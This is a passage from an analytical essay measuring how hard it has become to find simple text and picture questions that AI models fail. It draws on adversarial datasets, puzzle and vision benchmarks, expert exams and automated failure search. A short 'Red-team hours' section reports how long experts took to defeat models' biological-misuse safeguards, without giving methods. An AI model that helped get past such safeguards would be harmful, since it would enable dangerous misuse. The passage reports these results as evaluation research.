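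Memorization can't explain all of the successes on the car wash question. Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 came out in 2025, before Kévin's post, so the post wasn't in their training data unless their makers updated them without announcing it. Memorization can't easily explain the gains on SimpleBench either, since most of its questions are private. Companies could still have trained models on trick questions in general, which would teach a skill narrower than common sense but broader than recalling a single answer.

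Rewording the question is a more direct test. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 pairs of everyday questions with a hidden requirement. In 16 of the pairs, as in the car wash question, something has to be at the destination. One of these asks about walking across the street to have new tires put on a car. The second question in each pair removes the requirement with a small edit. For example, a person should drive to have a car washed, but can walk to the car wash to buy a gift card. A model that has only learned to answer "drive" gets the first question right and the second wrong.

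In results from July 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the car-wash-type questions correctly every time, so they had learned more than the famous answer. GPT-5.4 was right only 47% of the time. However, when the requirement was removed, Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the more cautious option in 18% of its answers, compared with 10% for people, so some of its success comes from caution.

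Li and colleagues also varied the distance to a car wash and to a coffee shop from 10 meters to 100 kilometers and measured how strongly seven open models preferred walking. If a model understood that the car had to be at the car wash, distance shouldn't affect its choice for that trip. But every model's preference for walking faded with distance in much the same way for both destinations. Needing the car only shifted the preference toward driving across all distances. Six of the seven models recommended walking to the car wash at short distances. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, recommended driving, but mainly because its preference for walking was weak even for a coffee shop 10 meters away.

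I think the best explanation is that the strongest models did get better at noticing hidden requirements, while others picked up a habit that happens to give the right answer. Li and colleagues' comparison doesn't include GPT-6 Astra or any version of Claude Fable, so the newest models may do better on both versions.

### How many drafts a new failure takes

The car wash question seems to have taken almost no effort to find. But nobody counts the trick questions that people try and chatbots answer correctly, so a viral post can't show whether such failures are getting rarer.

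Li and colleagues documented their process better. They drafted 141 candidate pairs with help from Claude and kept 100. At least four of five people had to agree on each answer, and the researchers finalized the questions before running any of the models on them. Because they didn't choose pairs that models had failed, the share of pairs that a model gets wrong shows how often a new question of this kind makes it fail. The table counts a pair as failed if the model's usual answer was wrong on either version.

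| Model | Correct on car-wash-type questions | Failed pairs out of 100 | Drafts per failed pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 28% | 59 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 37 | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 19 | 7.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 18 | 7.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 12 | 11.8 |

Finding a failure took about five times as many drafts for DeepSeek V4 Pro as for Llama 4 Scout. Many of the remaining failures are fairly mild. All 19 of Claude Opus 4.6's failures were overly cautious answers, such as driving when walking would be enough. A typical rater would have failed perhaps 13 pairs, so DeepSeek V4 Pro was already about as reliable as a person.

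Most of the human effort went into checking. Li and colleagues' raters gave about 3,600 judgments over three rounds, or 36 for each pair that made it into the test. Skipping this step is risky because question writers tend to overestimate how well people will do, as both Philip and Opper did. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well or better* argues that research on language comprehension also overestimated people, and that it underestimated models.

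SimpleBench doesn't appear to have an official successor. The closest thing may be *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026), a set of 100 questions covering 20 kinds of trap. One question asks whether to google the fix for a broken internet connection or call the provider. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking did best, with 80.3%, while GPT-4o scored 39.7%. On average, finding one wrong answer took 5.1 tries with the newer model and 1.7 with the older one.

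This threefold difference probably exaggerates how much harder such questions have become to find, since Tang based the traps partly on failures that people had already reported in older models. All eight models failed the same three questions every time, but BrainBench has no human baseline, so it's hard to tell whether those are the best questions in the set or have wrong answers in the answer key.

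Searching for questions that models fail can still produce low scores. Wu and colleagues used language models to write and repeatedly revise trick questions based on the car wash idea, and kept versions that a strong reasoning model failed. One kind of question involves lighting a lighter 50 meters underwater. On the resulting 1,145 questions, Claude Opus 4.6 avoided the trap only 44.5% of the time, although it had answered all of Li and colleagues' hidden-requirement questions correctly. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 54.8%.

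A model that points out the problem but carries on with the task still fails. GPT-5.5 did this on 21.7% of the questions and missed the problem entirely on 32.4%. The checkers were also language models, so it isn't clear how many of the questions ordinary people would find easy. Even so, Wu and colleagues' results suggest that someone using software to search could find plenty of text questions that the leading models of mid-2026 fail.

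## Pictures that people read at a glance

Failures that are easy to find seem more likely to last with pictures than with text. A typed question gives the model everything in words, while a question about a picture may depend on exactly where two lines cross, which even people find hard to describe.

### Photographs and crowdworkers

*Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (Sheng, Singh and colleagues, 2021) applied the method of *Adversarial NLI* to photographs. Workers on Mechanical Turk looked at a photo, typed a question about it and saw the answer from a model that had won a 2020 contest in answering such questions. If they thought the answer was wrong, other people checked it. One worker asked for the brand of a television in a photo. It was an LG, but the three models whose answers the paper shows for this example answered Sony or Samsung.

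The workers claimed that the model got 43.71% of their 75,669 questions wrong, and the checkers confirmed 37.69%. Finding a confirmed failure took 5.25 tries and 226 seconds on average.

Sheng and colleagues concluded that fooling models was "a lot easier" with pictures than with sentence pairs, where the verified error rate was only 9.52%. The difference seems smaller when measured by the number of tries and the time needed, which both fall between the figures for the first two rounds of *Adversarial NLI*.

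The picture study's figures are also hard to reconcile. An error rate of 37.69% implies 2.7 questions per confirmed failure, about half the number of tries the study reports. The total of 75,669 may leave out many unsuccessful tries, in which case the true rate would be closer to 19%.

The answer format probably explains part of the gap between pictures and sentence pairs. A model choosing among three labels will be right a third of the time by guessing, but it can't easily guess the brand of a television. The claimed error rate for pictures was almost the same as the 44.0% for RoBERTa in *Beat the AI*, where the model also had to produce an answer. So in 2021, it was not obviously easier to fool models with pictures than with text in general.

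Workers did waste less effort with pictures. Checkers confirmed 86% of the claimed failures, compared with 62% and 49% in the first two rounds of *Adversarial NLI*. People may find it easier to agree on what a photo shows than on what a sentence implies. But these checkers also had a simpler job, because they saw the model's answer and only had to judge whether it was wrong.

### Pictures drawn by a script

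Later researchers found ways to produce failures in bulk. Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and two colleagues did so in *Vision language models are blind* (2024), largely by writing programs that draw simple shapes. Their test, BlindTest, has seven tasks, such as saying whether two circles overlap, counting how often two lines cross, and identifying which letter of a word has a red oval around it. The line-crossing task alone has 1,800 images.

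Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, averaging 77.84%, and GPT-4o scored 50.23%. Random guessing would score 24%. The team decided against standard eye charts, partly because GPT-4o could already read them. That is the only idea they describe dropping for that reason.

BlindTest's expected human score is 100%, but no one was tested, so how easy the tasks are for people hasn't been measured. Most people can surely see whether two circles overlap. Counting nine interlocking circles or tracing the routes on a small subway map takes more care, and a few mistakes wouldn't be surprising.

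Once such a program exists, producing another failure costs almost nothing. At its measured accuracy, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would fail on about one in every 4.5 new pictures. But models did much better when the researchers moved the shapes apart, and some reached nearly 100% accuracy. For two small open models, a simple classifier could get the right answer to the circle and line tasks from the model's internal representation of the image at least 99% of the time. These two models had the information but didn't turn it into the right words, which is easier to fix than lacking the information.

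*An Exam for Active Observers*, released in July 2026, took the same approach further. Its six authors wrote a program for each kind of puzzle, then had an image model repaint the drawings as realistic scenes. Tangled loops, for example, became ropes on driftwood. Repainting could have changed the number of loops and made the recorded answer wrong, but the human testers' high scores suggest this rarely happened.

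The researchers don't describe removing any pictures that models solved. Coding agents that could write their own image-processing software scored between 24.7% and 50.6%, compared with 10.6% for the best model without tools. The tasks take people a bit longer than a glance, since following a rope through its crossings takes several seconds.

### Clocks and children's puzzles

One person can still build a picture test on which frontier models do far worse than people. In 2025, Alek Safar designed 36 clock faces and used them to make ClockBench, a test with 180 clocks and 720 questions. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*, five people averaged 89.1%, while the best of 11 models scored 13.3%.

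ClockBench is easy for most people but not trivial. Some of its clocks show impossible times, which the reader has to notice, and others include seconds or a date. Some questions require working out the time after turning a hand by a given angle or moving to another time zone. It is unclear from the available accounts whether Safar dropped any designs that models could read.

Scores rose fairly quickly at first. The leaderboard on ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, which includes models up to Gemini 3 Pro, has a top score of 39.4%, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports 50.1%. Extra reasoning may have lowered scores. On the leaderboard, GPT-5's chat version scored 32.8%, but the same generation's high-reasoning version scored 11.1%.

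Current models are probably better at reading clocks. *It's Always 10:10* (2026), a study of how image generators draw clocks, used GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 to read the positions of the hands. That suggests some confidence in their accuracy, but it isn't a ClockBench score, so these records don't show whether the benchmark is still hard.

The title of ZeroBench, another test from 2025, calls it "impossible" for the models of the time. Its questions are laborious for people too, so the test is less relevant to this comparison, which covers tasks that people find easy.

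Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) built *BabyVision* to test skills that people learn in early childhood. They chose about 100 example images using textbooks for children under 12 and standard vision tests, then searched the internet for similar ones. They found roughly 4,000 candidates and made 388 questions from them. One question shows a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core, each at the end of a winding line, and the solver has to follow the lines to the right trash cans.

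Sixteen adults, all with college degrees, averaged 94.1%. Their lowest score on any of the 22 kinds of question was 77.8%, on one that involves unfolding a cube. So most of the questions would probably meet the Google team's three-in-four rule.

The claim about small children rests on less evidence. Groups of 20 children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12, all from one school, tried only 20 of the questions. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model at launch, scored about 20 percentage points below the six-year-olds on those questions and 49.7% on the full test.

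BabyVision excluded about 90% of its candidate images, removing those that contained a lot of text, required cultural knowledge or didn't support a clear question. Two experts then had to agree on each answer. As with the ARC-AGI-3 games, the low launch scores are more informative because the paper doesn't describe selecting questions that models failed.

A better harness removed many of the failures. *ResVision* (2026) describes a way of resizing images and letting a model inspect parts of them without losing the surrounding context. The average score of four models on BabyVision, weighted by the number of questions of each type, was about 44% when they looked at the images directly and 72% with this method. The average rose more on spotting fine differences, from 42% to 78%, than on following lines and paths, from 40% to 51%.

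A model that misses a small difference may have a poor view of the picture, but trouble following a line seems to be a more basic limitation. Someone looking for failures that are easy to find would do better to draw tangled lines than nearly identical shapes, at least until models learn to trace the lines.

### Text and pictures from the same students

None of these tests directly compares the effort of finding failures in pictures and in text. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (Santelmo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. In October 2025, they asked each student in a graduate AI course to propose five problems that looked easy for people but that frontier models got wrong. The class produced about 287 problems, which implies roughly 57 students if each supplied all five.

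After cleaning, 235 problems remained. About 109 used only text, 43 asked a question about a picture, and 84 asked the model to draw something, such as a dog with five legs. The students were free to choose, and they submitted more than twice as many text problems as questions about pictures. They didn't need pictures to come up with failures, but the gap isn't evidence that text failures were easier to find, since typing a question is quicker than finding a suitable image.

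The picture questions stayed hard for models longer than the text problems did. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered about 83% of the text problems and 67% of the picture questions correctly, so its failure rate was about twice as high on pictures. GPT-5.5 scored 84% on text and 59% on pictures. The picture set is small enough that a handful of questions could change these figures noticeably, but both models did worse on pictures. No model answered more than 60% of the object-counting questions correctly.

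Santelmo and colleagues removed about 52 problems that were duplicates, that models solved easily or that were too hard for people. They didn't report separate counts for the three groups. They judged human difficulty themselves rather than testing a panel, so "easy for humans" is less certain here than in BabyVision.

The class's effort is easier to picture than most other groups' because each student had to find five failures for a single assignment. If each student spent three hours on it, that would be 36 minutes per raw failure, or 44 minutes for each of the 235 problems that survived. Nobody recorded the real time, which could be quite different.

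### What GPT-6 Astra can see

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was a large step forward for vision. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) tested Astra and five other models on 55 collections of visual tasks, including BlindTest, BabyVision and ZeroBench. The paper combines the results by skill, so it gives no separate score for each collection.

| Skill | GPT-6 Astra | People |
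|---|---|---|
| Spatial reasoning in two dimensions | 96.0% | 95.8% |
| Spotting fine differences | 86.1% | 96.5% |
| Counting | 82.7% | 94.0% |
| Visual recognition | 77.0% | 98.9% |

Astra matched people on flat spatial puzzles, but not on recognizing or counting things. Many of the tasks came from older tests, so the results don't show how well Astra does on tasks designed to expose its weaknesses.

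*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, October 2026) tests understanding of things that a picture or video implies without showing, such as whether a car could fit between two parked sedans or why a man stops running after a bus. Astra scored 53.6%, compared with 93.1% for people. When the researchers hid the pictures, Astra's score fell to 6.6%, so it could answer few questions by guessing from the wording.

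Trained annotators wrote 3,466 tasks for the researchers, who were mostly from the companies Scale AI and Elorian. In three rounds, reviewers cut these to 1,164, then 559, and finally 522, mainly because tasks only tested eyesight or had debatable answers. The reviewers' criteria didn't include whether a model could solve the task.

The 3,466 tasks written yielded about 242 that Astra failed, or one failure for about every 14 drafts. This ratio overstates how hard it is to find a visual failure of any kind, because the reviewers threw out tasks that tested only eyesight, and Astra might have failed many of those too.

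Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) kept that kind of task in *HumanSightBench*. Their test, published in November by a team mostly from ByteDance, has 2,876 questions on skills such as reading odd lettering, following outlines and counting. In one picture, a comic-style speech bubble contains the misspelled word "cirto". Astra and three other models read it as "grito", the Spanish word for a shout, which one would expect to see there.

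This test has the strictest standard in this section for whether a question is easy for humans. Three adults who hadn't seen the models' answers each had 60 seconds to answer, and all three had to be right. A question could still pass after a reviewer's isolated mistake if another person confirmed that the question was sound.

Some questions are simple but still seem to take people much longer than a glance. One asks how many rings in a picture have the same color as a marked ring, and the answer is 106. To count them in 60 seconds, a person would have to identify nearly two matching rings per second without an error.

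Astra scored 65.6% on the whole test and 27.5% on counting, even though Su and colleagues gave models credit if any one of three tries was right. The counting score is far below the 82.7% that Rasheed and colleagues measured, probably in large part because Su and colleagues removed questions that models could reliably solve. They don't say which models they used as the filter or how many questions they removed, so finding questions that models fail could have taken much more work than the size of the finished test suggests.

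### Whether the effort rose

The table compiles the construction records. "Questions per failure" is 1 divided by the best model's error rate at release. It counts finished questions rather than drafts, so it leaves out the work of inventing and checking them.

| Test | Builders | Best model at release | Questions per failure | Removed because models solved them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlindTest, 2024 | 4 authors | 77.8% | 4.5 | Eye charts, as an idea |
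| ClockBench, 2025 | Alek Safar | 13.3% | 1.2 | Not recorded |
| BabyVision, January 2026 | 30 authors | 49.7% | 2.0 | None described |
| *An Exam for Active Observers*, July 2026 | 6 authors | 10.6% | 1.1 | None described |
| *Blind-Spots-Bench*, pictures only, July 2026 | 8 authors and a class | 66.9% | 3.0 | Some, number unknown |
| *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, October 2026 | 29 authors | 53.6% | 2.2 | None in the reviews |
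| *HumanSightBench*, November 2026 | 13 authors | 65.6% (best of three tries) | 2.9 | Number unknown |

The number of authors is a poor measure of effort because it leaves out most annotators and may include people who contributed very little. But these records give little evidence that picture tests now need much larger teams. Six people produced a test in 2026 that models failed more often than the one four people made in 2024.

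The number of questions needed to find one failure doesn't rise steadily either, and it depends heavily on what the builders chose to ask. ClockBench and *An Exam for Active Observers* each concentrate on things that models did very badly, so nearly every picture produced a failure. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* covers a wider range of situations and was tested on a stronger model, which still failed almost half of the finished tasks.

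The increase is clearer when the questions stay the same and only the model changes. On *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.0% and GPT-6 Astra, released about two months later, scored 53.6%. The number of drafts per failure therefore rose by half, from about 9.5 to 14.3. On *HumanSightBench*, the same two models scored 37.2% and 65.6%, which implies an 83% increase in questions per failure. The true increase may be smaller if the builders used GPT-5.6 Sol to choose the questions, since that would have artificially lowered its score.

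Checking doesn't seem to have become more laborious. In 2021, Sheng and colleagues had at least two people check each claimed failure and then collected ten answers to each confirmed question, or at least 12 judgments per question kept. The three rounds for *Humanity's Sixth Sense* required at least 5,189 reviews, or about 10 per task kept. Each review in 2026 probably took longer, though, because reviewers also had to check detailed grading criteria and some tasks involved watching a video.

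It's also difficult to say how long these tests stay hard. No reported score on an individual test from 2024 to 2026 reaches the 85% mark used for the ARC-AGI versions, but the newest models' results on BlindTest and ClockBench are missing, and the others are less than a year old. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose so fast that a low score in July is weak evidence of a low score in December.

Judging by the records, finding each new visual failure did not take more effort than finding the last. As models improved, existing kinds of question produced fewer failures, and builders switched to other kinds, often with no more people or checking than before. Sheng and colleagues recorded just under four minutes per confirmed failure in 2021, but none of the later builders reports how long their writers took, so the time can't be compared.

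## Paid question writers, red-teamers and automated search

Most builders of picture tests published only the questions they kept. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a 2025 test for which academics competed to stump frontier models, provides a fuller record of failed attempts. Its questions are far too hard for most people, so they aren't examples of tasks that humans find easy and models fail, but the record shows how often motivated experts could stump the models of the time. It is unclear whether test builders turned to experts because they had run out of easier material.

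### 70,000 attempts for 2,500 questions

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that sells training data, organized the exam. Nearly 1,000 people contributed questions. Most contributors were professors, researchers or others with graduate degrees. The organizers' paper in Nature, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), gives a count for each stage.

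| Stage | Number | Attempts per question |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts against the models | over 70,000 | – |
| Questions that beat the models | about 13,000 | 5.4 |
| Candidates after expert review | 6,000 | 11.7 |
| Questions in the public test | 2,500 | 28 |

The last figure is a little too high, because the organizers also accepted questions for a private set.

To pass the first stage, a question had to stump several frontier models. On multiple-choice questions, the models had to score worse on average than random guessing. Academics writing very hard questions for the models of 2024 succeeded in about 19% of attempts. This is close to the 17% success rate, before checking, of crowdworkers writing sentences for RoBERTa in 2019 in the second round of *Adversarial NLI*.

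The comparison is loose, partly because an attempt isn't necessarily a new idea. When a model reached the right answer through bad reasoning, the organizers encouraged the writer to change the question, for example by adding answer choices. If each revision counted as an attempt, the writers had far fewer than 70,000 ideas.

Checking the questions also took a lot of work. Reviewers with graduate degrees gave each of the 13,000 questions one to three reviews in the first round, which works out to between 5 and 16 reviews for every question in the public test. Organizers and expert reviewers then reviewed the better questions again.

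The prize pool was $500,000, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. That is $200 per public question, but most accepted questions won no money. Their writers were offered co-authorship of the paper instead, which may be worth more than $500 to an academic.

The prize money is therefore a poor measure of the cost of the work. If an attempt took half an hour on average, 70,000 attempts would take 35,000 hours, or 14 hours per public question. The prizes would then pay about $14 an hour, much less than most professors could earn by consulting.

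The exam has lasted longer than the recent ARC-AGI versions. OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0% at launch, and GPT-5 later scored 25.3%. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*, the researchers thought models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025. But in February 2026, Gemini 3 Deep Think held the record at 48.4%.

Claude Opus 5.5 has since scored 61.4%, the highest result on the *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark* leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. The newest models may do better. Human experts score around 90% in their own fields, so the exam still separates models from experts after almost two years. But the firm now lists the full exam as a legacy test on its *Intelligence Benchmarking* page and uses a 1,000-question version, HLE-Diamond, in its main index.

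### Why the writers were experts

One of the exam's questions asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Another asks for a translation of a Roman tombstone inscription.

Easy questions that models failed were still available around the time of *Humanity's Last Exam*. The best models failed about half of SimpleBench's trick questions and nearly all of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. *Humanity's Last Exam* used expert questions because it was meant to measure expert knowledge, so it is only weak evidence that simple failures had become expensive to find.

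Commercial question writing has moved in the same direction. Scale AI and several other companies pay people to write prompts that leading models get wrong, both for tests and for training data. These jobs at first went largely to general crowdworkers and now often go to doctors, lawyers, programmers and scientists. The companies rarely publish how many prompts they reject or how long an accepted prompt takes to write, so outsiders have to infer how the cost of finding such prompts has affected this shift.

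Suppose a general worker earns $20 an hour and takes three hours to find a verified failure, so each failure costs $60. A specialist who earns $100 an hour would have to find one in 36 minutes to match that. If the specialist takes an hour, each failure costs $40 more, which is worth paying only if the company values failures in medicine or law more than simple ones.

Companies have good reasons to value specialists' work more. A model that makes mistakes in contracts is less useful to law firms, and a lawyer's corrected answer can help train the next version. Companies also need specialists to check the answers. Miscounting coffee mugs is embarrassing, but few customers would pay extra for a chatbot that counts them correctly.

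Non-specialists also still seem able to find failures. Students found five each for a course assignment in late 2025, and a Mastodon user found the car wash question a few months later, apparently with little effort. The shift to specialists therefore probably reflects what companies want to buy more than a shortage of simple failures. The cost of finding failures may matter more for text than for pictures, since the strongest models now make few mistakes on many kinds of simple text question.

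*Humanity's Last Exam* mostly recruited people for their knowledge of a subject, not for the expertise in models' weak spots that Kiela and colleagues expected to become essential. A professor of ornithology, for example, may know nothing about how models fail.

Google's *Humanity's First Exam* came from a well-funded search for simple tasks that frontier models fail. Kelly and colleagues began with 500 prompts from social media, public lists of failures and elementary-level reasoning exams. They identified 23 basic skills from these prompts, then wrote new tasks for each skill. Each task had to be simple and relatable and have "shock value", meaning that a frontier model's failure would seem absurd.

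Google did not pay for much of the initial exploration, because members of the public had already tried simple questions on new models and posted the embarrassing answers. A full estimate of the cost of finding such questions would include the value of the public's time.

### Red-team hours

Companies and governments also pay red-teamers, who try to get past the safeguards that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes one of the steepest increases in the effort needed to find any kind of AI failure. Experts needed 10 minutes to defeat one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than 7 hours to defeat those of a model released six months later.

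When a safeguard fails, the model does something its developer trained it not to do. This does not count as failing a task that is easy for humans, because there is no simple task that a panel of ordinary people could solve for comparison. Finding the failure also takes expertise, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

The increase is also weak evidence about whether models' abilities are becoming more even. AISI compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attack and found that differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The strength of safeguards depended mostly on how much work a company had put into them, and they were often much weaker outside biology.

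Part of the increase comes from comparing different kinds of work. The 10-minute failure used a weakness that was already public, while the 7-hour one required finding a new weakness. The same problem can affect records of simple failures. Retrying a famous trick question takes seconds, so in a series that starts with known questions and ends with new ones, the time per failure will rise even if models haven't changed.

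### Writing assistants

Software can make people much faster at finding failures. In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) gave crowdworkers an assistant that suggested questions about Wikipedia passages. The workers could use, edit or ignore each suggestion. As in *Beat the AI*, they had to write a question whose answer appeared in the passage, and they earned a bonus if the model got it wrong.

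The study randomly assigned workers to 20 versions of the task and collected 2,000 validated questions for each. Three other workers checked each question. The study measured efficiency mainly by how many seconds workers spent writing per validated question that fooled the model.

| Condition | Validated error rate | Median time per question (seconds) | Time per validated failure (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
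| No model to fool, no assistant | 0.63% | 57 | 11,537 |
| Model to fool, no assistant | 1.86% | 62 | 4,863 |
| Assistant suggests likely questions | 3.09% | 54 | 2,458 |
| Assistant first suggests questions the model gets wrong | 6.30% | 64 | 1,262 |
| Assistant also suggests answers | 9.46% | 44 | 668 |

In the last three rows, workers also had to try to fool a model, and the assistant had been trained on questions that people wrote to fool earlier models.

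With the best assistant, the time workers took to find each model failure fell from 81 minutes to 11. This was mostly because they needed fewer questions per failure, 11 instead of about 54. They also wrote each question a little faster.

The biggest gain after adding the assistant came from changing the order of its suggestions. The software tried its questions on the target model in advance and started by showing workers the ones the model answered worst. Many of these questions were probably bad, but workers could fix them or choose others.

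Suggestions helped even in a version of the task where workers weren't trying to fool a model and the assistant was trained only on ordinary questions. When the assistant ranked questions that a model got wrong above the others, workers produced a failure every 1,760 seconds, much faster than unaided workers who earned bonuses for failures.

The model was unusually hard to fool for its time. It was an ELECTRA model trained on both human and artificial adversarial questions, and ranked first on Dynabench's leaderboard for this task. Some of the same researchers had earlier recorded a validated error rate of 8.8% against RoBERTa, so the drop to 1.86% meant that unaided workers needed nearly five times as many questions to find each validated error. Bartolo and colleagues attribute the drop to a stronger model and stricter checking.

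The best assistant brought the rate back up to 9.46%, slightly above the 8.8% for RoBERTa. Someone who looked only at these two rates would think that models hadn't improved, because the assistant hid their progress. The assistant's effect was much larger than that of practice in the small study of annotator learning.

The figures leave out the work of building the assistant, which was trained on tens of thousands of questions that crowdworkers had already written to fool older models. They also leave out the time of the checkers, who judged only whether each question and answer were valid.

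### Models that search for failures

Newer systems write the questions themselves. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, use a language model with web search and a programming tool to write questions, work out the correct answers and test another model on them. The system starts with questions from an existing benchmark and repeats four steps:

1. It chooses an earlier question to build on.
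2. It writes either a close variation of that question or one on a very different topic.
3. It checks the target model's answer against the reference answer.
4. It updates its record of which questions lead to failures.

The choice in the first step uses a formula from Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs:

priority = failure rate + β × √(log(total tries) ÷ tries on this branch)

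A branch is a question and the new questions derived from it. The first term favors branches that have produced many failures, and the second favors branches the system has rarely tried. The constant β sets the balance between the two terms.

Suppose one branch has produced 10 failures in 20 tries and another has produced none in 2 tries. If β is 1, their priorities are about 0.89 and 1.24, so the system tries the second branch again. If β is 0.5, the priorities are about 0.70 and 0.62, so it continues with the first.

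Human writers face the same choice, and *Humanity's First Exam* suggests that someone who has found one simple failure can usually find several variations of it. For each of their 321 original tasks, Kelly and colleagues tried to write four variations that at least one of seven models would fail, and they gave up on only six tasks. Requiring only one model to fail was lenient, though, and the team didn't report how many variations it discarded.

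Huang and colleagues tested 12 models with their system, starting from five benchmarks that cover academic knowledge, language, programming, common sense and popular misconceptions. The table shows average error rates across the five benchmarks for four of the commercial models.

| Target model | Average error rate | Generated questions per failure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 66.6% | 1.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.6% | 1.7 |
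| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.8% | 2.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 39.8% | 2.5 |

The first two models came out in 2024 and the other two in 2025. The newer pair took roughly 50% more questions per failure. Fatigue and experience don't affect an automated searcher, so running the same one against successive models would avoid some of the problems with human writers. However, none of these four models is close to the current frontier, and two or three questions per failure is still very few.

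The numbers are low partly because of repetition. When the search against Grok 4.1 Fast started from academic questions, 66% of its steps were variations on earlier questions, so ten failures might come from two or three distinct weaknesses. For this reason, Huang and colleagues group similar failures and aim to find many different groups.

*ProbeAgent* (2026) describes a similar approach for AI agents, which carry out tasks with software instead of answering a single question. Its system collected 1,244 failures in 347 generated environments and produced 536 descriptions of what went wrong. In a comparison of 961 of these failures, the largest group of similar ones contained only 11.

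The system split the 264 failures in one conventional category, "incomplete work", into 163 groups. This suggests the search was finding many different problems, although finer descriptions also produce more groups. Most of the failed tasks probably wouldn't count as easy for humans, since they involve operating software that many people have never used.

The bigger limitation of automated search is that ProbeLLM's formula doesn't reward questions that people find easy. A system with web search can write a question about an obscure fact, confirm the answer and record the model's failure, even if almost nobody could answer the question from memory.

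People would have to test the results, and that could easily cost more than the search. Suppose each generated question costs 10 cents in computing, so that finding one Grok 4.1 Fast fails costs 25 cents. Having four people spend a minute and a half each on that question, about the median for *Humanity's First Exam*, would add $1.50 at $15 an hour.

If 43% of the questions survived, as in *Humanity's First Exam*, each verified failure would cost about $4.05. Making the search free would save only 58 cents of that. Google's tasks came from people trying to write simple ones, so a machine's questions would probably survive less often. At a survival rate of 10%, each verified failure would cost $17.50, including $15 for the human testers.

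## What the cases share and why their costs are hard to compare

The table compares the cases. In each row, the first figure is for the weaker or earlier model and the last is for the stronger or later one, except in the picture row, which runs from the oldest test to the newest. The ARC-AGI costs start with the second version. Useful life is again based on the 85% mark, and an empty cell means there is no usable record.

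| Case and format | Dates | Unit of effort | First figure | Last figure | Human-ease bar | Useful life | Direction of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial NLI, sentence pairs | 2019 | Examples per verified failure (Wikipedia texts) | 5.5 | 14.5 | Two checkers agree with the writer | 7 years so far | Up |
| *Beat the AI*, reading questions | 2020 | Questions per answerable failure | 1.9 | 2.8 | One of three people answers correctly | | Up |
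| ARC-AGI, grid puzzles and games | 2019–2026 | Testers' base pay per accepted task | $165–215 | $414–504 | Two people solve it | 5 years, then 11 months, then 5 months | Up per task, down per level |
| SimpleBench, trick questions | 2024–2026 | | | | | 22 months | |
| Li and colleagues, everyday questions | 2026 | Drafts per failed pair | 2.4 | 11.8 | Four of five people agree | | Up |
| Seven picture tests | 2024–2026 | Finished questions per failure | 4.5 | 2.9 | Varies | | No clear trend |
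| *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, pictures and video | 2026 | Drafts per failure | 9.5 | 14.3 | | | Up |
| *Humanity's First Exam*, text and pictures | 2026 | | | | Three of four people solve it | Saturated at release | |
| *Humanity's Last Exam*, expert questions | 2024–2026 | Attempts per question that beat the models | 5.4 | | None (written for experts) | Nearly 2 years so far | |
| ProbeLLM, questions written by software | 2026 | Questions per failure | 1.5 | 2.5 | None | | Up |

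### The common pattern and its exceptions

When searchers kept making the same kind of task for stronger models, each failure took more attempts. This holds for all five rows marked simply "up" and for one task that isn't in the table. In that task, described by Kiela and colleagues, trained analysts spent four rounds writing posts to trick a hate speech detector. The detector's error rate fell as the researchers retrained it.

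The increases range from about 50% to almost fivefold, but their sizes aren't comparable. The almost fivefold increase in Li and colleagues' data is between a fairly weak open model and one of the strongest models they tested. The increase of about 50% on *Humanity's Sixth Sense* is between two OpenAI models released about two months apart.

The pattern weakens when builders can change the task. New texts made failures easier to find in the last round of Adversarial NLI, and failures on picture tests have not clearly become harder to find, probably because the builders kept moving to new kinds of picture. Even when the task stays fixed, failures can become easier to find from one model to the next. ELECTRA, for example, was easier to fool than BERT despite a slightly better benchmark score.

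Only ARC-AGI has a record of its tests staying useful for less and less time. Adversarial NLI has lasted longest, which fits Kiela and colleagues' hope that tests of this kind would last long enough to justify their cost. But this is probably partly because few companies have tried to beat it.

People who build benchmarks say the work has become harder. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed*, one speaker recalls that it used to be "too easy" to make a benchmark on which models started at zero. Builders now have to be cleverer, and they sometimes misjudge what models can already do. The remark covers benchmarks in general, including ones that are hard for people, so it applies only loosely to tasks that people find easy.

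The records from after 2022 give the number of drafts, the number of finished questions or the testers' pay. None gives the hours people spent finding each task that was easy for humans but that a model failed.

### Changes in the searchers and their tools

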